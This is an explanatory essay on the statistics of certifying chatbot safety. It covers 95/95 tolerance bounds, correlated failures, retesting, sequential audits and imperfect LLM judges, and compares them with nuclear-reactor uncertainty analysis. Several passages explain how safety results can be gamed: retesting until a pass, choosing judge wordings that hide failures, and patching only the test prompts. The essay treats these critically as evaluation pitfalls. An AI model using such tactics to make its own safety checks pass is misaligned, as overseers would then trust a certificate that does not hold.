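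| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on p with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 27 | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 17 | 16.0% |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 13 | 21.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 25.9% |

The design effect describes the variance of an average, so it only approximates the chance that a test finds no failures. For example, if one prompt in ten gives a harmful response half the time and the others never do, p is 5% and ρ is about 0.47. The formula gives a 40% chance that all 60 responses are harmless, but the true chance is 35%. Treating the responses as independent would give less than 5%.

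A bigger difficulty is that an evaluator who sees no failures can't estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. Evaluators often handle clustering by resampling whole tasks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), for instance, resamples its 162 tasks 10,000 times, keeping all the results from each task together. This doesn't help when a run has no failures, because every resample will have none either.

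Counting prompts instead of responses is safe because the resulting bound holds for any ρ. If a prompt has elicitation probability q, its m responses are all harmless with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, which is at most 1 − q. Averaged over the population, the probability that a random prompt gives no harmful response is therefore at most 1 − p. For 10 random prompts, the probability that none gives a harmful response is at most (1 − p)¹⁰, which leads to the 26% bound.

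Paraphrases cause a similar problem. A model that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse most rewordings of it, although innocent rewording sometimes changes the probability of harm a great deal. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to others. With a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with almost 94% in a same-sized sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. If the 520 prompts behaved like 100 independent ones, a run with no harmful outputs would give an upper bound of 3% on the probability of harm, instead of 0.57%.

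The wording of the prompts is not enough to determine how many of them are effectively independent. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) removed near-duplicates from AdvBench by comparing the prompts character by character, and kept 491. But the bound depends on whether the model's failures on different prompts tend to occur together, which can only be determined from its responses.

### How much model results cluster

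In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured ρ by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompt templates, and checking the code automatically. In about 80% of cases, a model either solved a problem all five times or failed all five times. The median ρ was 0.74, so 495 runs gave about as much information as 125 independent ones, and the usual confidence intervals were about half as wide as they should have been. With corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

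These figures are for code at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably lower ρ. Larsen's study supports this for harmful requests. He gave 876 of them to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 settings. The range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes came from the judge, not the model. A second response therefore adds little for most prompts, but for a minority it can reveal a failure that did not appear in the first.

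Results on related questions are also correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for this clustering, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages, the ratio was 1.88. An evaluator who translates 59 prompts into ten languages should therefore not count them as 590 independent tests.

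Different models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models each answered the same 6,000 prompts and together gave 1,535 harmful responses, all to 509 of the prompts. If the failures had been spread at random, nearly 1,400 prompts would have had at least one. All seven models failed on 18 prompts, which would almost never happen by chance. A developer who tests several similar models on one set of prompts therefore can't add up the results as if they were independent.

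Zhou, Wen and colleagues also worked out when to collect more than one response per problem. If new problems cost nothing, one response to each gives the most precision for the money. On their benchmark, repeats were worthwhile only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. Prompts from a chatbot's logs are nearly free, so an evaluator who wants to bound p should use 59 of them once each. Those prompts should come from all of the traffic, because taking six from each of ten users would reintroduce clustering.

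### Testing until the model passes

A model's score can change when the same test is repeated. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark for operating particle-physics software, ran ten models on the same 28 tasks five times. The scoring was deterministic, but the number of tasks a model passed varied by up to three between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran a safety benchmark five times on one model and found enough variation that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation.

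A developer can exploit this by testing again until the model passes. A model with a 5% failure rate has a 4.85% chance of passing a given 59-sample test. Its chance of passing at least one of k fresh tests is

1 − (1 − 0.0485)ᵏ

which reaches 50% at 14 tests. If the developer reports only the final run, readers see 59 passes and no failures. When that run is the fourteenth, the 13 runs before it contain 767 responses, about 40 of them harmful on average.

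Retesting mainly helps models whose failure rate is near the limit. A model with a 10% failure rate still has less than a 3% chance of passing at least one of 14 tests. A developer who wants several attempts can keep the overall error probability at 5% by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With 14 attempts, each one requires 110 clean responses instead of 59.

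Extending a test after a bad result also raises the chance of error. Suppose an evaluator starts with 59 samples and, whenever the model exceeds the allowed number of failures, moves to the next longer design described earlier, up to 181 samples. A model with a 5% failure rate then has about a 12% chance of passing at some point. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test without limit is certain to get a false positive eventually.

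Rerunning the same prompts after patching a model may provide hardly any evidence about its failure rate. Suppose a model responds harmfully to three of 59 prompts. The developer trains it to refuse those three, and it then passes all 59. It would also have passed if the patch had blocked only those three exact prompts, which would leave the failure rate practically unchanged. The 59 prompts were a random sample for testing the old version, but they aren't one for the new version because the developer used their results to build it.

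Each new version therefore needs fresh prompts, and the developer still has to allow for the number of versions. If ten versions in a row have a failure rate of 5%, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them passes a 59-sample test. The developer can allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the first version and halve that chance for each later version. The total never exceeds 5%, however many versions there are. The first three versions need 72, 86 and 99 clean responses, and each later version needs 13 or 14 more than the one before.

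### Betting against a high failure rate

Anytime-valid tests keep the error probability at 5% no matter how often the evaluator looks at the results or when they stop. One way to understand them is as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 5% or more. Each harmless response multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

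0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

so the evaluator neither gains nor loses on average. If the rate is higher, the evaluator loses. Somebody who starts with $1 and never gets a favourable bet has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. An evaluator who does reach $20 can therefore stop at once and state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

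Reaching $20 takes 73 harmless responses in a row, compared with 59 in the fixed test. After one harmful response, the evaluator can continue but needs 113 responses in total, compared with 93 in the fixed test that allows one failure. The extra responses are needed because the evaluator is free to stop at any time. The multipliers are the likelihood ratios of the sequential test described earlier, but the evaluator can also change the size of each bet, or choose the next prompt, based on the results so far. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

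The 95/95 rule amounts to an all-or-nothing version of this bet. Each harmless response multiplies the money by 1/0.95, and one harmful response loses everything. After 59 harmless responses, a starting dollar has grown to $20.62. A developer who retests with a new dollar after every loss has staked $14 by the fourteenth attempt, so ending with $20.62 is weaker evidence than it would be on the first attempt.

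### Auditing where the model looks weak

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use such bets for audits in which people choose test cases as they go along, often only 10 to 50 of them. They look for a failure mode, which they define as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the population and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor picks a group of inputs that looks weak, given the results so far.
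2. The auditor draws an input at random from this group, and somebody scores the response.
3. The result changes the auditor's winnings on a bet against the claim that the system has no failure mode.
4. After a set number of observations, the auditor opens a second bet, against the claim that their own search has led them to a failure mode.
5. If the first bet reaches $20, the system fails the audit. If the second one does, it passes.

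An experiment compared several kinds of audit on 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85% accuracy, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of the questions, and the error probability was 5%. The simulated system was made worse at chemistry by varying amounts, and each kind of audit ran 100 times with up to 250 observations. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. An auditor who had to learn where to look did much better than those who followed a fixed plan. No method reported a failure mode when there was none.

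Zhou, Vossler and colleagues then audited a real system that extracts information such as housing status from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor received only numerical representations of the queries, not the category labels, yet it came to sample mostly from the categories with low agreement.

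The method is better at proving that a system has a weakness than that it has none. In the simulations, the fixed-plan auditors often passed systems that had a failure mode. These passes were correct for those particular audits, but a reader could easily take them for proof of safety. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before the set number of observations is complete. They also show that a pass certifies the whole system only in the limit of a very long audit, by an auditor who is sure to find a failure mode if there is one.

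For rare harms, a group that covers 5% of inputs is very coarse. The auditor also picks prompts because they look weak, so the results don't give a bound on p for ordinary traffic.

Monitoring has no natural end, so anytime-valid tests suit it. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses one to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. A regulator could run such a test through a public interface to find out whether a provider has quietly changed an approved model.

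### Harm that the judge misses

A certificate based on a judge's labels covers only what the judge flags. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and a the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The overall share of flagged responses is then

f = s p + a(1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the failure rate, giving p = (f − a)/(s − a). Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. When there are no false alarms, a is 0 and the formula reduces to f/s.

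After 59 responses without a flag, the flag rate f is at most 4.95%, with 95% confidence. False alarms can only add flags, so s p is never more than f, and the harmful response rate p is at most 4.95% divided by s. If the judge catches 60% of harmful responses (s = 0.6), the bound is 8.25%, about the same as for 35 tests with a perfect judge. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 99 unflagged responses. With the correction for clustering as well, six unflagged responses to each of 10 prompts give a bound of 43% with the same judge.

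False alarms make a clean result harder to get, but they don't weaken it. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, even a perfectly safe model has a 70% chance of at least one flag in 59 responses. People can clear false alarms by checking the flagged responses, but this won't uncover harmful responses that the judge missed.

Published figures for s vary widely. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other audio, the judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses, with 43 false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tests agents that remember earlier tasks, the judge caught 95% to 100% of unsafe cases, but 31% to 50% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. With judges like these, the bound stays close to 5%.

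Other judges miss much more. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges missed 42% of the harmful responses to benign prompts, often because the response presented the harmful content as information. For those judges, 59 clean responses give a bound of 8.6%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on agents that carry out transactions for real customers. If a judge catches only one in five failures, as that title says, the bound is 25%.

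Judges also detect some harms better than others. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One judge, Fanar, had up to about 20 misses for every false alarm. Its safety filter also blocked it from assessing many of the violations, and evaluators should not count a missing verdict as a pass.

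### When the catch rate is itself an estimate

*Catching One in Five* argues that a judge's measured miss rate should correct the reported result, not just appear beside it. But the miss rate is also an estimate, and the 42% miss rate in *Structured Visual Narratives* comes from only 45 harmful responses. The judges caught 58% of those. If the 45 responses were independent and representative, we can be 97.5% confident that the judges catch at least 42% of harmful responses. After 59 responses without a flag, we can be equally confident that f is at most 6.1%. Dividing this bound on f by the lower bound on the catch rate gives an upper bound on p of about 14%. The overall confidence is 95% because the two 2.5% error probabilities add up to 5%.

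With 450 harmful responses and the same measured rate, the bound would be about 11%. But only 3.1% of the responses in that study were harmful, so finding 450 to test the judge on would have required labelling about 14,000 by hand, and a safer model would require even more.

Easier ways to collect harmful examples can bias the estimate. If an evaluator takes them only from responses the judge has flagged, the judge will appear to miss nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found four safety judges close to chance on responses to deliberate attacks, but it collected human labels only for responses that another judge had flagged, so its results don't give s. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* instead plants known faults in correct records of an agent's work and counts how many the judges miss. This provides as many examples as the evaluator wants, but planted faults may be easier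 or harder to notice than real ones.

If an evaluator wants to allow some flags, false alarms matter as well. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this case. The evaluator estimates s and a from a small set of human labels and calculates the share of responses the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. The evaluator then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in all the estimates, and the model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than the result.

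If a model's true failure rate is exactly at the 5% limit, a judge with s of 60% and a of 2% would flag 4.9% of its responses. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses, and people have labelled 50 harmful and 450 harmless ones to estimate s and a. The formula then lowers the threshold to 3.7%, so a model has a better than even chance of passing only if its true failure rate is below about 2.9%. If the evaluator knew s and a exactly, the threshold would be 4.5%, and a rate below 4.4% would be enough. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about a, the false-alarm rate.

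Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. Weak judges also make the corrected estimate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate's variance grows with 1/(s − a)², so it is nine times as large when s − a is 0.3 as when it is 0.9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that published evaluations typically give the judge's raw, uncorrected rate without a confidence interval.

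Feng and colleagues also say that evaluators should choose the judge using separate data. Otherwise, trying out judges becomes another way of testing until the model passes. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, one per model for each request. The same judge model then labelled them under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm. The measured failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 and from zero to 4.2% for MiniMax M2. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was right, but a developer who picked the most favourable one could have reported no failures for MiniMax M2 without changing any responses.

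## How nuclear regulators tested and disputed the method

The wording of a judge's instructions can change a measured failure rate more than any increase in sample size. Reactor analysts had a similar problem when they compared their 95/95 limits with each other's and with measurements, because the limits depended heavily on each group's models and inputs. They also disagreed about what the rule requires when a reactor must meet several safety limits at once.

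### A simulated accident and a temperature limit

A large loss-of-coolant accident begins with a break in one of the main pipes that carry water to the reactor core. The water escapes and the nuclear reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel until emergency systems refill the core. The temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel usually peaks once while the water escapes and again while the core refloods. Analysts cannot test this in a power plant, so they check their simulation codes against experiments in small test facilities and then use the codes to calculate what would happen in a full-size reactor.

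The first uncertainty analysis of this kind, in 1989, varied fewer than ten inputs. The analysts ran the simulation about 100 times, fitted a polynomial to the results and drew about 50,000 random values from it. The order-statistics method that GRS proposed in 1994 needs no fitted curve, because the analyst varies all the inputs in every run and takes the limit directly from the ranked results.

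The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) attributes only one of the two percentages in the 95/95 rule, the content, to the US requirement of a high probability of staying within the limits. Under a 2009 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, analysts may also state a confidence level, such as 95%, to account for the limited number of runs. By then, analysts commonly read the US requirement as 95/95.

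A content of 95% means something different here than it does for a chatbot. Prompts vary from one user to the next, but the heat conductivity of the fuel at a given temperature has one true value, and analysts give it a distribution because they don't know that value. The population of simulated accidents therefore reflects the analysts' beliefs, and covering 95% of it is not the same as covering 95% of future accidents. Two groups with different beliefs have different populations, and each can compute a valid limit for its own.

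### Several safety limits at once

US rules limit several quantities, including the cladding's temperature, how much of it oxidises and how much hydrogen forms. If the cladding gets too hot in 3% of runs and oxidises too much in a different 3%, at least 95% of runs meet each limit but only 94% meet both. Pál and Makai warn that separate tests of two outputs therefore don't provide enough information to declare a system safe.

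Attila Guba, Makai and Pál worked out joint limits on temperature and oxidation in 2003. Under their method, 95% of the population must be within both limits at once. Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, instead assumed that the regulations apply to each output separately. They called their approach "bracketing" and the joint one "coverage". Yuri Orechwa published comments on their paper in 2005, and the exchange continued until 2007.

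A box with 95% content and 95% confidence takes 93 runs, which the analyst can use as follows:

1. Take the highest temperature in the 93 runs as the temperature limit.
2. Set that run aside, and take the highest oxidation in the other 92 runs as the oxidation limit.

Each limit uses one run, so the share of the population inside the box has the same distribution as the share below the second largest of 93 values of a single output. With three outputs, the analyst sets aside two runs and needs 124 in total.

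Nutt and Wallis showed that the confidence depends on how closely the outputs are correlated. The table applies both definitions to 59 runs, using the highest value of each output as its limit:

| Relation between the two outputs | Confidence that each limit covers 95% of its own output | Confidence that 95% of the population is within both limits |
|---|---|---|
| They always rise together | 95.2% | 95.2% |
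| They are independent | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| One falls whenever the other rises | 90.5% | 80.1% |

With bracketing, 72 runs are enough to restore 95% confidence in the lower two rows. Coverage takes 93.

An analyst who only wants to know whether the reactor meets all its limits can use 59 runs. Pál and Makai's sign test counts a run as a success only if every output is acceptable. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution regardless of how many outputs there are or how they are related. If all 59 runs succeed, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would meet every limit.

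That supports a weaker statement than one about the highest values in the sample. Suppose the highest temperature in the 59 runs is 1,050 °C and the regulatory limit is 1,200 °C. The analyst can certify the regulatory limits because they were fixed before the runs began. The box formed by the highest temperature and the highest oxidation in the sample is smaller, and the analyst chose it after seeing the results, so the confidence for that box could be as low as 80%.

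The dispute seems to have been less about mathematics than about what the regulations require applicants to show. A chatbot evaluator must also decide what to show. If 59 random responses are all acceptable on toxicity, privacy and dangerous advice, they support a 95/95 statement about all three together. To publish a joint limit on the three scores, the evaluator needs 124 responses.

### Ten groups and one experiment

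In 2004, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began the BEMUSE programme, in which expert groups separately analysed the same accidents. The first was LOFT L2-5, an experiment in which engineers simulated a large pipe break in a small test reactor. The groups could compare their limits with the measured temperatures.

Before dealing with uncertainty, each group made a base calculation with its best estimate of every input. In the first round, 14 groups calculated peak temperatures from 970 to 1,250 K, which ranged from 92 K below the measured peak to 188 K above it. The groups used seven different codes and divided the facility into between 82 and 673 regions. Some groups that used the same code got different results.

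Ten groups then calculated uncertainty bands, each with a lower and an upper limit. Nine used order statistics. The tenth, the University of Pisa, estimated the errors of its calculation from earlier comparisons between its code and experiments. Each of the nine chose its own uncertain inputs, from 13 to 64 of them, and decided how far each input could vary.

In the second half of the programme, 14 groups did the same for a large pipe break at Zion, an American power plant. There was no measured accident to compare with, so this exercise could only show how well the groups agreed. The organisers recommended a common list of 20 uncertain inputs with set ranges, because the ranges had varied so much in the first half.

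| | LOFT, first peak | LOFT, second peak | Zion, highest peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between base calculations | 151 K | 213 K | 141 K |
| Largest difference between upper 95/95 limits | 158 K | 208 K | 221 K |
| Runs per group using order statistics | 59–150 | 59–150 | 93–300 |

These differences are large for a safety decision. All the upper limits for Zion were below the regulatory limit of 1,477 K (about 1,200 °C), but two were within 30 K of it. For each of the first and second peaks, no single temperature was inside every group's band, so at least one band for each peak would have missed the true temperature, whatever it was.

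The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the differences mainly to the base calculations and to the ranges that groups chose for their inputs. At Zion, the groups' upper limits were 53 K to 239 K above their base calculations. The group with the smallest gap used only the 20 common inputs, which left out uncertainty about the code's physical models. The number of inputs mattered little as long as a group included the influential ones.

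The codes could respond very differently even to identical inputs. When the groups lowered the maximum power of the fuel rods by the same proportion, the peak temperature fell by 5 K in one group's calculation and by 108 K in another's, although both had divided the core into regions in a similar way.

### The bands that missed the measurements

In the LOFT exercise, eight of the ten groups' bands contained both measured peaks. The Spanish group UPC set its lower limit above the measured first peak, which is an error on the cautious side. The Swiss institute PSI erred in the dangerous direction by setting its upper limit below the measured second peak. Its base calculation was too low, and it added very little margin above that.

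Two misses among 20 bands are weak evidence against the method, because each limit leaves out up to 5% of the population even when everything is right. But the groups did worse at predicting when tanks of emergency water would begin to empty into the reactor. Four of the ten upper limits on this time were below the measured value, and another equaled it. The experiment was also more than 20 years old, so the groups had access to the measurements while choosing their inputs.

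An uncertainty band covers only the errors that the analyst has included in the inputs. One French group, for example, found that it had represented friction in a pipe incorrectly, and randomly varying the other inputs would not have made up for that mistake. The group corrected it, while another kept its earlier calculation to avoid adjusting it to the known results.

### Could more runs have closed the gap?

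Five groups repeated their LOFT analyses with more runs. The French institute IRSN went from 59 runs to 590, and its upper limit for the first peak fell from 1,233 to 1,186 K. Another French group, CEA, went from 100 to 1,003, and its limit fell from 1,246 to 1,225 K. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that these changes are small compared with the differences between groups, and concludes that analysts should be more concerned with their base calculations and inputs than with their number of runs.

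That comparison understates how unreliable a single set of 59 runs can be. CEA also divided its 1,003 runs into separate samples of 59 and compared the highest value in each. These values varied by about 150 K, almost as much as the limits from the ten groups. The Korean institute KAERI did the same with 3,500 runs and found a spread of roughly 200 K for the first peak and 250 K for the second. Shockling's mock analyses showed similar scatter. Some of the disagreement between groups on the LOFT limits could therefore have been due to chance.

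The agency's conclusion still seems right because the base calculations, which involve no random sampling, differed by as much as the limits did. Also, when the groups used more runs for Zion, which should have reduced the scatter, their upper limits were further apart than before.

CEA also tested how much the shape of the input distributions matters. Replacing bell-shaped distributions with flat ones, over a somewhat narrower range, raised the upper limit for the first peak by 30 K. Keeping the bell shape but cutting off more of the tails lowered the limit by 15 K. A roughly correct range therefore seems to matter more than an exact shape.

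More runs are useful when the calculated upper limit is close to the regulatory limit. The Russian group EDO Gidropress got an upper limit of 1,450 K for Zion from 93 runs, only 27 K below the regulatory limit. With 999 runs, the upper limit fell to 1,416 K. The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests 150 or 200 runs in such cases.

The agency calls the methods mature enough for licensing, but also writes that the differences "raise concerns about the validity of the results". Glaeser of GRS coordinated the report, and GRS had proposed the method most of the groups used, so he had some stake in the favourable judgement. The agency's two statements can both be true, because the ranking of results works as the theory predicts, but a regulator who receives one group's limit can't tell from it how much another competent group's limit would differ.

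### When a simulation crashes

Reactor simulations sometimes stop before they finish. An analyst who leaves these runs out no longer has a random sample, because the conditions that crash a simulation may also produce the highest temperatures.

The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends assuming that the crashed runs would have given the worst results. With one crash, the highest completed result counts as the second largest, so the analyst needs 93 runs, 92 of them completed. With two crashes the analyst needs 122 completed runs, and with three, 150.

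PSI made 120 runs for Zion, and four of them crashed. It treated the remaining 116 as more than enough, because using the second largest value as the limit requires only 93. But if the four crashed runs were the hottest, the second largest of the 116 completed results is the sixth largest of all 120, and its confidence is only 56%. Under the agency's rule, the highest completed result would be the fifth largest overall, which requires 181 runs, so PSI needed 177 completed runs in addition to the four that crashed.

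Analysts can still use some of these runs. If a simulation crashes well after the peak temperature, and that peak is within the range of the completed runs, the analyst can keep it. This was the case for most of the groups. An analyst can also keep a run that finishes after a purely numerical repair, such as shortening the time steps.

A chatbot test can lose results too, for example when a request times out or the judge returns no verdict. If 58 responses are harmless and one is missing, the evaluator has a possible failure and needs 92 harmless responses in total. Sending the prompt again is reasonable after a network fault. Resending is much harder to justify if the judge failed because of what the response said, since those responses are probably worse than average.

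### A Canadian test with known answers

Canada's CANDU reactors have detectors that measure power and shut the reactor down automatically when a reading reaches a limit called the trip setpoint. If the setpoint is too high, the shutdown may come too late to keep the fuel channels from drying out, and if it is too low, the operator has to run the reactor at reduced power. The best setting changes with the state of the core, for instance after refuelling, but the operator has to choose a single setting in advance.

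In 2010, Paul Sermer and Fred Hoppe of the engineering company AMEC NSS proposed a method for two operators, Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power. The method is meant to find a setting that, with 95% confidence, acts in time in at least 95% of events in which the reactor's power slowly drifts upwards. This is a tolerance limit, but calculating it takes more than ranking 59 results, because the available data on past core states come from computer codes with errors of their own. The method has to separate real variation in the core from those errors, and it does so using approximations and several estimated constants.

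The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the country's regulator, commissioned an independent review from a statistician. O’Hagan (2013), in *OPG/BP 2010 EVS Methodology for Calculation of NOP Trip Setpoint*, found the theory mathematically correct and then tested the method on artificial problems. Real reactor data couldn't show whether a setting was right, because nobody knows the correct setting for a real reactor. In an artificial problem, the tester can calculate it:

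1. Define exactly how the core varies, and simulate a very large number of events to find the highest setting that acts in time in 95% of them.
2. Draw a limited sample of core states, and add simulated code errors, to imitate the data that an operator would have.
3. Give these data to the method, and record the setting it recommends.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and count how often the recommended setting is higher than the correct one.

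A method with 95% confidence should recommend too high a setting at most 5% of the time. In some tests, O'Hagan gave the method wrong information, such as an incorrect size for the code errors, to see how much this mattered.

There were three sets of tests, each more realistic than the last. The first set used a highly simplified problem, and in several of its tests the method's limit was unsafe more than 5% of the time. The second set used a related problem, estimating a limit on the power in the fuel channels. In one test with 100 sampled core states and correct information, the limit was unsafe 14.2% of the time, and the unsafe limits left an average of 29.3% of cases uncovered instead of 5%. In another test, with modestly wrong information, the limit was unsafe almost every time.

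The third set of tests was as close as possible to the real problem, and the method did well on it. It recommended too high a setting well under 5% of the time, except in some tests where someone had accidentally set one value unrealistically. In very many tests, it never made this error in thousands of attempts. O'Hagan gave these results the most weight, but there were relatively few simulations because they took so much computation.

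### Three situations where protection might fail

Two of O'Hagan's nine principal findings were favourable, that the theory was sound and that the method gave adequate protection in the great majority of tests. Four others concern the method's complexity and its assumptions. It assumes, for example, that two kinds of variation in the core are independent, that the errors in the codes have a simple known structure, and that various estimated constants are exact. The remaining three describe situations in which the method might not protect the reactor.

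The first is when the operator overestimates the errors in the computer codes. Even a modest overestimate could make the recommended setting too high far too often. This is surprising, because engineers usually consider it cautious to assume more uncertainty. It probably happens because the method subtracts the assumed errors from the variation it observes. If it subtracts too much, the core appears steadier than it is.

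The second is that better data sometimes had the wrong effect. In some tests, more accurate codes moved the average recommended setting further from the correct one, when they should have moved it closer. In others, a change in how the errors were correlated moved the average closer to the correct setting but also increased the scatter, and both effects make a setting above the correct one more likely. Such settings were not frequent enough in the tests to break the 5% limit, but they might be with values that nobody tested.

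Finally, the method's good results depended on a safety margin that nobody could fully explain. Its settings were usually lower than necessary, which protected the reactor even when some of the information was wrong. This margin appeared to shrink as the operator collected more data.

The tests therefore couldn't show that the method works for every reactor. O'Hagan concluded that anyone who wanted to use it would have to show that it works in their application. He suggested that operators do this by running similar tests with their own reactor's data and plausible errors. He also suggested that the regulator develop a standard set of tests with clear criteria for passing.

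O'Hagan still preferred a tolerance limit to the older method for choosing trip settings. Simple versions of the older method never set an unsafe limit in the second set of tests, but only because their limits were much too cautious. A Bayesian alternative he built for comparison did better than the industry method on the simplest problem but clearly worse on the second, so no quick replacement was available.

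### What the regulator did next

The regulator continued to work on tests of this kind, and in 2014 three of its staff members and O'Hagan published two of the artificial problems. Serghiuta, Tholammakkil and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Testing and qualification of confidence in statistical procedures* that a formal process with detailed tests designed for the particular application might provide the necessary confidence in a method. They wanted such tests to identify where a method is valid as well as whether it passes.

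The regulator also wanted to be able to check the operators' settings itself. O'Hagan (2016) designed a calculation for this purpose in *Application of Bayes Method in Evaluation of ROP/NOP Trip Setpoint*. The paper also reports that some of the older method's probability distributions were statistically unsound, and that the method gave only an average success rate, with no indication of how certain that rate was.

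An average can hide a serious doubt. Suppose the evidence is equally consistent with a setting that works in 99% of events and one that works in 93%. The average is 96%, which seems to meet a 95% target, but there is a 50% chance that the setting doesn't meet it. O'Hagan's design separates the two kinds of uncertainty with a simulation inside another simulation:

1. Draw one plausible description of how the core varies, given the evidence.
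2. Simulate many events using that description, and record the share in which the shutdown comes in time.
3. Repeat this with many other descriptions, and report how often the share reaches the target.

The result is the probability that the setting meets the target. O'Hagan recommended that the software offer several statistical models, because the result could depend on which one the analyst chose.

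Meanwhile, the industry revised its method, making many of the changes in response to O'Hagan's first review. In June 2021 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission announced in an *Advance Contract Award Notice* that it intended to hire him again to review the 2016 and 2018 versions. Operators were already using these versions in their analyses, sometimes for new purposes such as changing the core to produce isotopes. The Commission's staff had found several technically challenging points and wanted an independent check of whether the new versions still worked when some of their assumptions were wrong.

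A favourable review of one version of the method did not settle whether the next version was acceptable. The regulator also turned to someone outside the companies that developed and used the method, and it required in its notice that any competing bidder be independent of the developers too.

### Lessons for testing language models

Evaluators should publish the input distribution along with the limit. For a chatbot, this means stating where the prompts came from, how they drew them, which ones they excluded, what share was in each language and topic, and which settings the model used. The common list of inputs in BEMUSE made the groups' disagreements easier to trace, though it didn't resolve them. Readers could see, for example, that one group's narrow band left out uncertainty about the physical models. Without such details, two evaluators who report different limits for the same chatbot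 can't find out why.

Before relying on a test, the evaluator should also try it where the truth is known. For example, the evaluator can collect a large set of stored responses, exactly 5% of which people have confirmed are harmful, then repeatedly draw 59 at random, have the usual judge score them, and record whether they pass. If the whole procedure works, about 48 out of 1,000 such trials will pass. If the judge misses 40% of the harmful responses, about 166 will pass, and the evaluator will know that something is wrong before using the test on a new model. Like the Canadian tests, these trials should include wrong assumptions that could plausibly occur, such as prompts in an unexpected mix of languages.

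The margin between the limit and what is acceptable should allow for errors that random sampling doesn't reveal. Pál and Makai also called for a larger safety margin, but because the maximum varies from sample to sample. Taking more samples reduces that variation but doesn't correct a badly chosen input distribution, so the evaluator has to estimate the effect of that choice separately. Two teams could independently build their own prompt sets and choose their own judges. If their upper bounds on the failure rate are 1% and 4%, the 1% bound may be far too low, and a cautious developer would plan for at least 4%.

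An evaluator who can limit how much the traffic changes can calculate part of the margin. If the total variation distance between test prompts and real prompts is at most two percentage points, the evaluator has to show a failure rate of at most 3% in testing to support a limit of 5% in use, which takes 99 harmless responses instead of 59. But the two-point figure is itself a judgement, and the BEMUSE groups' input ranges show how widely specialists can differ on such judgements.

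## Prompts chosen to cause harm

A margin for changes in traffic is enough only if the changes are small. Someone who wants a harmful response can send only the prompts most likely to produce one, and those prompts can all fall in the small share of the population that a tolerance limit leaves uncovered.

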